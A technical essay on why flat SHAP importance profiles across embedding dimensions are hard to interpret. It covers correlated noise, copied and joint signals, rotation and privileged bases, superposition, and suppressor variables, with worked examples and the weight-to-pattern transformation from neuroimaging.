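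Those 64 numbers could carry more signal than ten independent ones. The effective dimensionality that van der Plas and colleagues used is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the data, and it treats all directions alike, whether or not the classes differ along them. In the hypothetical embedding, a correlation of 0.01 lowers the effective dimensionality of the noise only from 768 to 713, but it reduces the dimensions' combined value to that of 89 independent ones, because the shared noise lies along the direction in which the classes differ.

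The same noise can be harmless if some dimensions shift up and others shift down. Suppose the class difference is +0.1 on half of the dimensions and −0.1 on the other half, while every pair still has a correlation of +0.01. The best classifier subtracts the second half from the first, which cancels the shared noise. Its AUC is 0.976, marginally better than with no correlation. *The sign rule and beyond* (2013) notes that the ceiling found for identical neurons does not generalise to populations whose neurons respond differently to stimuli. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a study of the hippocampus, uses the more general condition that noise can limit the information in a large pool only if some of the noise lies along the signal direction. Even that condition depends on how one measures information. In a simulation of two neurons, *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations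 are beneficial for population coding* (2024) found that correlations designed to do the most harm became increasingly helpful as they grew stronger.

So the number of dimensions is a poor guide to how strong the combined signal will be. The combined strength depends on how the noise in the dimensions is related to the class difference, which an importance chart doesn't show. The AUC of 0.975 is an example of what pooling can achieve, not an estimate for any real embedding.

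### Added, copied and joint signals

So far each dimension has contributed its own small part. A Shapley value can also be small for two quite different reasons, as four simple games show. Each game has $k \ge 2$ players, and in the first three the players earn a total of 1.

In the additive game, every player adds $1/k$ whoever else is present. In the game of perfect copies, each player has all the information, so any one player earns the full 1 and the rest add nothing. In the joint game, the players earn 1 only when all of them are present. For example, suppose the players are fair coin tosses and the label is their parity, meaning whether the number of heads is odd or even. All the tosses together determine the label, but with one toss missing the label is still fifty-fifty. In the last game, there is no signal.

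| Game | Payoff of a coalition $S$ | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score | One player alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive signal | $\lvert S\rvert/k$ | $1/k$ | $1/k$ | $1/k$ |
| Perfect copies | 1 if $S$ has any member | $1/k$ | 0 | 1 |
| Joint signal (parity) | 1 only if $S$ has all $k$ members | $1/k$ | 1 | 0 |
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*WeightedSHAP* (2022) describes the Shapley value as a simple average of a player's contributions at each position in the order of arrival. The score of one player alone is its contribution at the first position, and the leave-one-out score is its contribution at the last. With copies, a player adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 otherwise. With parity, it adds 1 if it arrives last and 0 otherwise. In the additive game, it adds $1/k$ at every position. The contributions sum to 1 in all three cases, so the Shapley value is always $1/k$.

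Covert and colleagues criticise scores based on only one position, since leave-one-out scores miss copied signals and single-player scores miss joint ones. They recommend averaging over all subsets, which avoids both errors, but the average no longer shows whether a signal is copied or joint. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that a Shapley value such as 7.2 has no clear interpretation. A Shapley value of 1/768, for example, is equally compatible with a dimension that can be deleted without loss and one that the model cannot work without.

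For an analyst who wants to compress an embedding, how the signal is arranged across dimensions matters more than the size of the score. If the dimensions are perfect copies, 767 of the 768 are superfluous. If the signal is additive, each deletion removes 0.13% of the total, and if it is joint, a single deletion destroys it all. The leave-one-out and single-player scores clearly separate copied signals from joint ones, but they are less useful for recognising an additive signal, because both are then 0.0013, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a modest dataset. The payoff of all the players together is much better for that purpose, since it is 1 for an additive signal and 0 when there is no signal.

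Real embeddings probably mix these patterns, and even partial copying can change a ranking. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give an example with three on–off features. The outcome occurs if the first feature is on and at least one of the other two is on. With information about the outcome as the payoff, the Shapley values are 0.65 for the first feature and 0.15 for each of the others. Adding three copies of the first feature cuts its value to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.18, so the feature that the outcome always requires drops to the bottom of the ranking. They point out that if a scientist suspects that one biological mechanism causes a disease, and measures many proteins related to it, each protein will appear less important as the number measured grows.

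Their alternative is to score a feature by the largest contribution it makes to any coalition, which copying does not change. In the table, this score would be 1 for both copied and joint signals, but still $1/k$ for an additive signal. That seems right, because a dimension in the additive game contributes very little to any coalition, and no scoring rule will make it look important by itself.

### How a fitted model divides credit among copies

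The row for perfect copies assumes that the payoff is the information available to each coalition. Under interventional SHAP, the fitted model's weights determine the shares instead. Suppose two dimensions are always equal and a linear model gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Predictions on real items depend only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, but each dimension's SHAP value is proportional to its own weight under Lundberg and Lee's linear formula.

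Because the two dimensions are copies, the weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (5, −4) all give identical predictions on real items. If both dimensions are standard normal, the aggregate SHAP values are 0.40 and 0.40 with the first pair of weights, 0.80 and 0 with the second, and 3.99 and 3.19 with the third. Copied information can thus produce two equal scores, a single nonzero score, or two large scores from contributions that mostly cancel. Which pattern appears depends on how training sets the weights, including any penalty on large ones.

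Observational SHAP and SAGE as originally defined give perfect copies of a feature equal scores, whatever the model's weights. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes Shapley-based scores because they can credit features the model doesn't use and because most features end up with a nonzero score. Covert and colleagues think crediting unused features may be desirable in some cases. In practice they compute SAGE by filling in missing features independently of the known ones, as interventional SHAP does, so copies are no longer guaranteed equal scores.

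### The same profile without a signal

The hospital example shows that dimensions can each receive a low score while jointly carrying a strong signal. But we can't infer a joint signal from a flat profile alone, because an embedding that contains no information can produce almost the same chart.

Suppose the true risk depends only on age, with a weight of 0.3, plus random noise with variance 1. The hospital doesn't know this and fits all 769 inputs by ordinary least squares, using twice as many patients as inputs. Every embedding dimension has a true weight of zero, but the fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the noise. Their standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, the same size as the weights in the original example. Age again has the highest score, around 0.24, while the dimensions average 0.023. The dimensions' scores are more uneven than before, but the embedding again contributes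 a variance of about 1.0 to the output.

This time the contribution has no predictive value. On new patients, the model's mean squared error is about 2.0, compared with 1.09 for a model that predicts the same average risk for everyone and about 1.0 for one that uses age alone. The SHAP chart doesn't show this because SHAP values are calculated without the true outcomes. A penalty on large weights would reduce the problem, but detecting it requires comparing the predictions with known outcomes.

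*A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) describes a model that did not benefit from an embedding. The model predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using records of about 100,000 stays. Adding 32 components from an embedding of clinical notes slightly lowered the AUC on unseen patients, from 0.648 to 0.638. The researchers attribute this to tree models' difficulty with dense vectors. They had also generated the notes from the patients' structured records, so the embedding added little new information. In such a model, low importance scores for the embedding components may mean that they carry no strong extra signal.

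Rescaling the scores makes the two situations even harder to tell apart. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) calculates an aggregate SHAP value for every dimension of the embeddings produced by SensorFM, a model of data from wearable devices. To compare different health predictions, the paper divides the scores for each prediction by the largest one. This is sensible for comparing how importance is spread across dimensions, but it removes the absolute size of the scores. If all 768 scores are equal, they all become 1, whether each was originally 0.03 or 0.00003.

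If a model predicts new items well from the embedding alone, the embedding must contain a signal. But low importance scores for every dimension don't show whether the dimensions hold separate small parts of that signal, copies of the same part, or pieces that are informative only together.

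## The view that single dimensions are the wrong unit

A signal can be arranged among a given set of dimensions as separate parts, copies or joint pieces. A more radical view is that single dimensions are the wrong things to score, because they depend on the axes used to write the embedding. Importance that is spread evenly across the dimensions in one set of axes can be concentrated in a few dimensions in another.

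Suppose the dimensions of a 768-dimensional embedding are independent standard normal variables, so the embedding is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in every direction. A model outputs the first dimension and ignores the rest. By the linear formula, the first dimension has an aggregate SHAP value of 0.80 and the other 767 have zero.

Now rotate the axes at random. Every vector keeps its length and its distance from every other vector, and rotating back restores the original numbers, so the rotation loses no information. The new dimensions $z_j$ are again independent standard normal variables. But the model's output now depends on all of them, with weights $q_j$ that form a random vector of length 1:

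$$f(x) = x_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{768} q_j z_j \qquad\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{768} q_j^2 = 1 \qquad\qquad \overline{\phi_j} = 0.798\,|q_j|$$

The weights average about 0.029 in absolute value, so the 768 aggregate SHAP values average about 0.023. The largest is usually near 0.10. The chart has changed, but the model still gives the same output for every item.

A change of axes can also concentrate importance in a single dimension. In the hospital example, all 768 dimensions of the notes embedding had the same small weight. If one axis is rotated to point along the diagonal, where all the old dimensions increase together, that axis gets a score of 0.80 and the other 767 get zero. This is possible for any linear model, whatever the distribution of the data, because an axis along the model's weight vector has all the weight. Rewriting the speaker embedding this way would leave a single bar in the importance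 chart of the linear regression that predicted pitch.

For a single linear regression, a flat importance profile always depends on the choice of axes, because rotating them can put all the importance on one axis. This tells the analyst little, since that axis is just the regression's own prediction, rescaled. The more interesting claim is that an embedding has features of its own, such as plurality or formality in a word embedding, and that each feature lies along some direction whichever model uses the embedding. If that is right, a score on one dimension mixes several features together, and the analyst should score the directions instead.

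### Distributed codes and random directions

This idea is much older than SHAP. The chapter *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local representations, which give each thing its own unit, with distributed ones, which spread each thing over many shared units.

The term "distributed" has since become ambiguous. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate this with sixteen pictures that combine four shapes with four colours. A local code has sixteen neurons, one for each picture. A code can be more distributed by representing shape and colour separately, with four neurons for each. It can also be more distributed by representing more items than it has neurons, as a binary code does, since four on–off neurons have $2^4 = 16$ states. A model that only has to detect red needs four neurons in the local code, one for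 each red shape, but only one in the eight-neuron code. It needs at least two in the binary code, because a single on–off neuron splits the pictures eight and eight, and only four are red. So a more distributed code can make an attribution either flatter or sharper, depending on the sense of "distributed".

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether single units deserve special attention. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by looking for what the images that activated it most had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this with held-out images for a network trained on handwritten digits and for the image classifier AlexNet, then repeated it for random directions (random weighted combinations of units). The images for a random direction looked just as related as those for a unit. They concluded that the space as a whole, not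 its individual units, contains the semantic information. They thought the case was even stronger for word vectors, because these are stable only up to a rotation.

Four years later, a more careful test gave the opposite result. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared each unit's responses with a large set of images labelled for objects, parts, textures and colours. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its area of strong response overlapped enough with the area labelled as that concept. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

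The layer was about as useful after the rotation as before. In a related experiment, AlexNet's upper layers, retrained to classify scenes, reached 51.7% accuracy from a rotated representation and 51.9% from the original. A network could still use the information, but it no longer lined up with individual axes.

The two results can be reconciled because Szegedy and colleagues judged a direction by the few images at its extreme, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured it over a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues also found rotated directions whose top images looked like a consistent set of heads, even though the directions tracked heads poorly overall. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite later work in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. They take such patterns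 as weak evidence about how a network represents anything. The 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues therefore shows that looking at top examples can't distinguish units from random directions, not that units are no better.

### When the axes are special

Zhou and colleagues' result is about units in a convolutional network. It may not carry over to word vectors, because not every layer has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that something about the network makes the axes special.

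Suppose a layer computes $h = Wx$ and the next layer computes $Uh$. Let $O$ be any rotation. Replace $W$ with $OW$ and $U$ with $UO^\top$:

$$(UO^\top)(OW)x = U(O^\top O)Wx = UWx$$

The output is the same for every input, even though every number in $h$ may have changed, so nothing in the network depends on the choice of axes.

Many word-embedding models learn a vector $u$ for each word and a vector $c$ for each context, and their predictions depend only on the products $u \cdot c$. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $M$ and every context vector by the inverse of $M^\top$ leaves these products unchanged, so the model's predictions do not determine even the angles between word vectors. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues say that it doesn't make sense to analyse the basis directions of a word embedding. They say the same of the residual stream, the vector to which each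 layer of a transformer adds its output.

An operation that works on each dimension separately removes this freedom. The common activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(1, -1)$. The result now depends on the axes, so a network may do better by aligning its features with them. In small trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found that adding a ReLU to the hidden layer made features align with neurons, and that many neurons came to represent a single feature.

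Training can also single out axes. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations favours them, since a vector of length 1 along an axis has a sum of 1, while the same vector at 45 degrees to two axes has a sum of 1.41. The more usual penalty on squared weights doesn't favour them, because rotation preserves sums of squares. Plain gradient descent also behaves identically in every rotated copy of a network. Adam, the most widely used alternative, scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. A layer can therefore end up with unusual dimensions even if it has no ReLU.

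Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, may make concepts less likely to align with single units. Zhou and colleagues found that it considerably reduced the number of interpretable units. They suspect that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily while it learns.

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether features lie along it, but doesn't guarantee that they do. The analyst's model can also privilege axes when the embedding model doesn't. A random forest splits on one dimension at a time, so training it on a rotated copy of the Hindi vectors would change its predictions, whereas unpenalised linear regression would predict the same values. If the Hindi vectors came from a model with no privileged axes, the forest had to distinguish Sanskrit words from Persian or Arabic ones by splitting on arbitrary dimensions, so low scores on all 200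 of them would be unsurprising.

### More features than dimensions

Rotation may not give every feature its own axis, because an embedding may represent more features than it has dimensions. If a 768-dimensional embedding had 768 features along perpendicular directions, the right rotation would make each feature readable from a single coordinate. With more than 768 features, no set of perpendicular axes is large enough to include one for each.

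Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such an arrangement. They generated artificial data with 20 features, varied how often the features were zero, and trained networks to compress them into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, as did a network with a ReLU on its output when the features were never zero. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to store more than five. It first placed features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and later formed more complicated arrangements.

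This is superposition in the simple sense of more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a more precise definition. Let $f_1, \dots, f_d$ be the values of $d$ features, and let each feature have a direction $w_j$ in a space with $m$ dimensions. The embedding is the weighted sum

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j w_j$$

A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

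- Interference: every feature in the set has a direction that is not perpendicular to that of at least one other feature in the set.
- Recoverability: some decoder can reconstruct every feature in the set from $h$, with an error of at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of that feature's variance.

Shi and colleagues use the first condition to distinguish superposition from rotation. If two features lie on the two axes of a plane and are rotated by 45 degrees, each dimension responds to both features. But the feature directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back separates the features completely. This code is distributed but not in superposition, and the same is true of the 768-dimensional example with a random rotation.

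The second condition depends on what kind of decoder is allowed. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which two features share one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A decoder that reads positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 is wrong only when both are present and cancel to zero. If $p = 0.01$, this happens once in 10,000 items, and the decoder accounts for 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, because no linear decoder reaches the required accuracy.

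Superposition can also be linear when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each short block of text. They then trained a network to compress these lists. Words that tend to occur together received similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". The overlap between features was useful here, although it is usually described as noise that the network has to filter out. If the words vary along only $m$ independent patterns, a linear decoder can recover all the words exactly from $m$ dimensions.

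Both kinds of superposition have the same consequence for the axes. A rotation preserves angles, so it can't make overlapping directions perpendicular.

### Several features in one dimension

It is now possible to write down what a SHAP value on one dimension contains. Suppose a model reads the embedding linearly, with a weight $v_k$ on dimension $k$, and let $w_{kj}$ be the $k$-th coordinate of feature $j$'s direction. Under the interventional value function, the linear formula gives

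$$\phi_k = v_k\,\bigl(h_k - E[h_k]\bigr) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_k\,w_{kj}\,\bigl(f_j - E[f_j]\bigr)$$

Every feature with a nonzero coordinate on dimension $k$ adds a term to the score. The terms can have either sign, so they can cancel.

These terms can form a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each feature. Each row adds up to a dimension's SHAP value, and each column adds up to a feature's contribution, which is usually what the analyst wants to know. Both sets of totals sum to the model's deviation from its average output, but neither set determines the other. For example, every row can total nearly zero while one column has a large positive total and another has a large negative total.

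Cancellation like this happens item by item, so it has a limited effect on a dimension's aggregate score. If the features are independent, their variances add, and a dimension that carries ten features varies more than it would with any one of them. Terms that cancel for one item reinforce each other for another, so the average of the absolute values stays well above zero. Cancellation alone can keep the aggregate score near zero only if features with opposite effects on the dimension almost always occur together. Superposition flattens an aggregate profile mostly as rotation does, by giving each feature a small coordinate on a great many dimensions.

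The feature of interest may account for only a small part of a dimension's score. For example, suppose 7,680 features share 768 dimensions. Each feature is independently 1 on one item in a thousand and 0 otherwise, so about eight are present at a time. The features' directions all have length 1 and overlap as little as possible in total. A result in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that no linear decoder can then account for more than $768/7{,}680$, or 10%, of the features' total variance.

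Yet the features are easy to detect. Take a model that reads along the direction of one feature. When that feature is present, the output rises by 1. The other features add cross-talk, which is unwanted signal picked up because their directions overlap with this one. For each feature, the squared overlaps with all the others sum on average to

$$\frac{d-m}{m} = \frac{7{,}680 - 768}{768} = 9$$

and each feature has a variance of about 0.001. The cross-talk therefore has a variance of about 0.009 and a standard deviation of about 0.095. A rise of 1 is more than ten times that, so a simple threshold at 0.5 will almost always give the right answer.

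If the feature is present in an item and its direction has coordinates of equal size, its own term in each dimension's SHAP value is $1/768$, or 0.0013. The terms from all the other features together are typically about 0.003 in size, and they can be positive or negative. So the score on a single dimension mostly reflects other features, and it may well be negative even though the feature is present and the model has detected it. Over all 768 dimensions, the feature's own terms add up to 1, while the others largely cancel, leaving the cross-talk of 0.095.

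The previous section's view accurately describes this as a weak signal in every dimension that becomes strong when pooled. The two views differ on what to do about it, because if the signal lies along one direction, adding up the scores of all 768 dimensions recovers the model's output but does not identify the features that produced it.

### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues use a smaller example that is easy to check by hand. Three features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to one another. The features are never negative. In coordinates, the directions are

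$$w_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_2 = \Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Bigr) \qquad w_3 = \Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Bigr)$$

Each feature below is either absent or present with a value of 1.

| Features present | Embedding |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) |

Suppose features 2 and 3 are both present, so the embedding is $(-1, 0)$. Some attribution methods replace an absent dimension with zero instead of a value drawn from the data. The second coordinate is already zero, so replacing it changes nothing, and its Shapley value with these methods is zero for any model.

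The second coordinate is the only one that distinguishes feature 2 from feature 3, because their directions have the same first coordinate. A first coordinate of −1 could come from feature 2 alone at twice its usual strength, from feature 3 alone at twice its usual strength, or from a mixture. The second coordinate would be 1.73 in the first case and −1.73 in the second. A value of zero means that the two features are present in equal amounts, so it is informative even though its attribution is zero. The attribution is zero because the features' contributions of 0.87 and −0.87 cancel.

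If at most two of the three features are present, a suitable decoder can recover their values, because every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination. The decoder takes the dot product of the embedding with each of the three directions, which here gives −1, 0.5 and 0.5. It then subtracts the smallest from all three and divides by 1.5, which gives the correct values of 0, 1 and 1.

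In the bottom row of the table, all three features are present in equal amounts, and the embedding is $(0, 0)$, the same as when none is present. Both coordinates again get zero attribution, but here the embedding has lost the information, so no decoder can recover the features. Zero attribution on a single item can therefore come from a cancellation that preserves the information or from one that destroys it.

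The choice of baseline has a large effect in this example. Suppose features 2 and 3 occur together on 98% of items and each occurs alone on 1%, while feature 1 never occurs. A linear model reads along the direction of feature 2. With a baseline of zero, the first coordinate has a mean absolute score of 0.495 and the second has 0.015, so an analyst would probably discard the second. Interventional SHAP instead compares each coordinate with its average over the data. The second coordinate's score stays at 0.015, but the first coordinate's score falls to 0.010 because that coordinate is nearly constant in these data. The coordinate that distinguishes the two features now ranks first, so the misleading ranking came mostly from the zero baseline rather than from superposition.

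Changing the axes will not give each feature a dimension of its own, because the plane has only two axes for three features. Rotating them can at best put feature 1 on the first axis, leaving features 2 and 3 spread over both. If the axes can meet at any angle, features 1 and 2 can each have one, but the three directions sum to zero, so feature 3 then has a coordinate of −1 on both. No choice of axes works when features outnumber dimensions. Giving each feature a separate number requires a longer list of numbers, which a sparse autoencoder is meant to provide. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

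### What a flat profile says about superposition

Superposition is enough to flatten a profile when each feature's direction spans many dimensions, as in the example with 7,680 features. But two features in superposition can also point in opposite directions along one axis, and the profile is then not flat, because that one dimension gets the whole score for both.

A flat importance profile can also arise without superposition. Perpendicular features produce one when they don't line up with the embedding's dimensions, and so do independent weak signals or copies of a strong signal spread across the dimensions. A model fitted to an embedding with no useful information can also produce one. A flat profile is therefore poor evidence for superposition, and showing that an embedding has more features than dimensions requires recovering the features and counting them.

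The same caution applies to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A research note on the LessWrong forum, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways to get such neurons without superposition. The features may be perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, they may be represented non-linearly, or the network may combine parts without having features at all. Shi and colleagues add a fourth, in which random starting values put two features on the same neuron and training leaves them there, even though the layer has room for both. They report that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network. That seems a serious gap, since researchers often treat superposition as the default explanation.

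There is better evidence that word embeddings in particular are sums of overlapping parts. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition to work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings. According to Shi and colleagues, Arora's group proved that, in an idealised model of how text is produced, such a word's vector is approximately a sum of the vectors for its separate senses, weighted by how common each sense is. Sparse coding, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, could recover the senses.

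All of this assumes that features are directions, and some may not be. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) objects that in a non-linear network, a direction's effect depends on how far along it the activations lie. Scaling up the activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off, which changes the calculation the direction feeds into. Shi and colleagues also cite language models in which a concept takes up several dimensions or lies along a curve. The months of the year, for example, can form a circle. One direction might separate January from July and another April from October, but no single direction represents the month.

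A circle can at least be confined to two axes. For some functions, no choice of axes helps at all. Take the isotropic embedding again, with a model whose output depends only on the length of the vector:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 768}}\sum_{j=1}^{768}\bigl(x_j^2 - 1\bigr)$$

Like the first model, which depends on one axis, this function has an output variance of 1. Each dimension has an aggregate SHAP value of about 0.025, close to the first model's average of 0.023 after its random rotation. But rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so this function has the same formula and the same 768 equal scores on every set of perpendicular axes. An analyst who sees only the two importance charts can't tell that only one of the models has a simple description on better axes.

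## The view that importance scores do not measure information

Rotating an embedding's axes can change every importance score without changing the information the embedding holds. Some researchers conclude that the scores do not measure information. A SHAP value describes how one fitted model responds to one of its inputs. Whether that input carries information about the target is a property of the data and does not depend on the model.

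*True to the Model or True to the Data?* treated a similar distinction as a reason to choose between two versions of SHAP. The more sceptical view in this section is that neither version measures how informative a dimension is.

### Information and usable information

The mutual information between a dimension $X$ and a target $Y$ is the average drop in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

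Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, so a dimension that determines the class carries 1 bit of information about it. A dimension that is statistically independent of the class carries none.

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Encrypting documents with a fixed key preserves all their mutual information with their topics, but an ordinary classifier could no longer predict the topics. Usable information allows for this by fixing a class of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers, and comparing the best predictions in that class with and without $X$:

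$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} E\bigl[-\log_2 f(Y)\bigr] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} E\bigl[-\log_2 f(Y \mid X)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $f(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class given $X$, and $f(Y)$ is the probability it assigns without $X$. If the target is the parity of two fair coin tosses, the tosses together carry 1 bit of information about it. A decision tree with two levels can use the whole bit, but a linear classifier can use none of it.

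An embedding cannot have more mutual information with a text's topic than the text does. It is useful because it makes more of that information available to simple models.

### An informative dimension with a score of zero

In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model uses only one of two identical dimensions. If the target equals their shared value, each dimension carries the full bit of information about it. Observational SHAP scores the two dimensions equally, but interventional SHAP gives the unused one a score of zero.

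A dimension that carries information can have an interventional score of zero even in the best possible model, so the zero is not always an accident of which copy the model learned to read. For example, let the target $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Dimension 1 is $z$ plus normal noise with variance 1, and dimension 2 is dimension 1 plus independent normal noise with variance 0.1. The sign of dimension 1 gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of dimension 2 does so 83% of the time. But dimension 2 adds no information about $z$ once the model has dimension 1, so the best model ignores it and its interventional score is zero.

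### Noise with a high score

A dimension can also be important to a model without being associated with the target. Let dimension 1 be the target $z$ plus noise $d$, so $x_1 = z + d$, and dimension 2 be the noise alone, so $x_2 = d$. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the target perfectly. Dimension 2 is a suppressor variable, meaning it has no association with the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another variable.

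| | Dimension 1 (signal plus noise) | Dimension 2 (noise alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 63% | 50% |
| Information about the target, alone | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| Information added to the other dimension | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Aggregate SHAP value, interventional | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| Aggregate SHAP value, observational | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The interventional scores follow from the linear formula, which gives $z + d$ for dimension 1 and $-d$ for dimension 2. These scores mostly cancel, so each is usually larger in magnitude than the output, which is always +1 or −1. The observational version gives dimension 2 half of its contribution when added after dimension 1. Scoring performance instead of output doesn't help either. With the best predictor for each coalition and squared error, SAGE also gives 0.55 and 0.45.

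Dimension 2 carries no information alone but supplies 0.92 bits to someone who already knows dimension 1, so whether it lacks information depends on which of these the analyst means. Shares that must add up to the total cannot equal the amounts each dimension carries alone, because those amounts sum to 0.08 bits here and to 2 bits for the perfect copies, while the total is 1 bit in both cases.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores for a more general case with two classes and correlated normal noise. They required that a feature count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Both versions of SHAP violated this condition, as did permutation importance, integrated gradients and several other popular methods. The methods that gave the suppressor zero all accounted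 for how the features vary together in the data.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failure in simulations, but notes that its effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. Embeddings seem likely to be affected, because their dimensions often share variation unrelated to the target, and a good classifier will subtract some dimensions from others to cancel it.

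Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a remedy that uses causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast, and observational Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. Their method averages over interventions that set the other features to given values, instead of conditioning on observed values, and it gives carbohydrates no importance. But it requires a diagram of what causes what, and nobody knows how to draw one for 768 unnamed dimensions.

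### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they began training classifiers on brain recordings. A linear decoder predicts a mental state from many measurement channels. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that the decoder's weights should not be read as a map of where in the brain the state arises. The weights have to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and a single weight doesn't show which of the two it is doing.

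In one of their examples, two classes differ by 3 units on channel 1 and not at all on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. SHAP is less misleading than the raw weights here, because it also accounts for how much each channel varies. But although channel 2 has no signal, SHAP's formula for linear models still gives it a substantial aggregate score of about 0.62, compared with 1.56 for channel 1.

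Their remedy is to turn the question around. Instead of asking how to combine the channels to get the signal, they ask how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Let $\hat{s} = w^\top x$ be the decoder's output, with all variables centred on zero. They look for a pattern $a$ such that

$$x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. Multiplying both sides by $\hat{s}$ and averaging removes the remainder and gives

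$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Each entry of the pattern is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output. The case with $x_1 = z + d$ and $x_2 = d$ is easy to check:

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

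The output has variance 1, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. It correctly places the signal in dimension 1 only.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. Penalties on large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, while the transformed patterns reached 0.96 or more. The weights also varied more from one dataset to the next. Brain researchers still use the transformation, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

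They warn that a decoder with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels, so a penalty that forces most weights to zero does not show that the signal is in only a few. Likewise, if a classifier needs only 10 of an embedding's 768 dimensions, that is not evidence that the other 758 contain no information.

The transformation also has limits. A pattern is only as good as the decoder it is computed from. For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each dimension and the target, which an analyst could calculate without training a decoder. It therefore misses signals that exist only in combinations of dimensions, such as parity. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the transformation to non-linear models by fitting a linear approximation around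 each item and transforming its weights. On a benchmark with known answers, this method assigned less importance to suppressors than the alternatives did.

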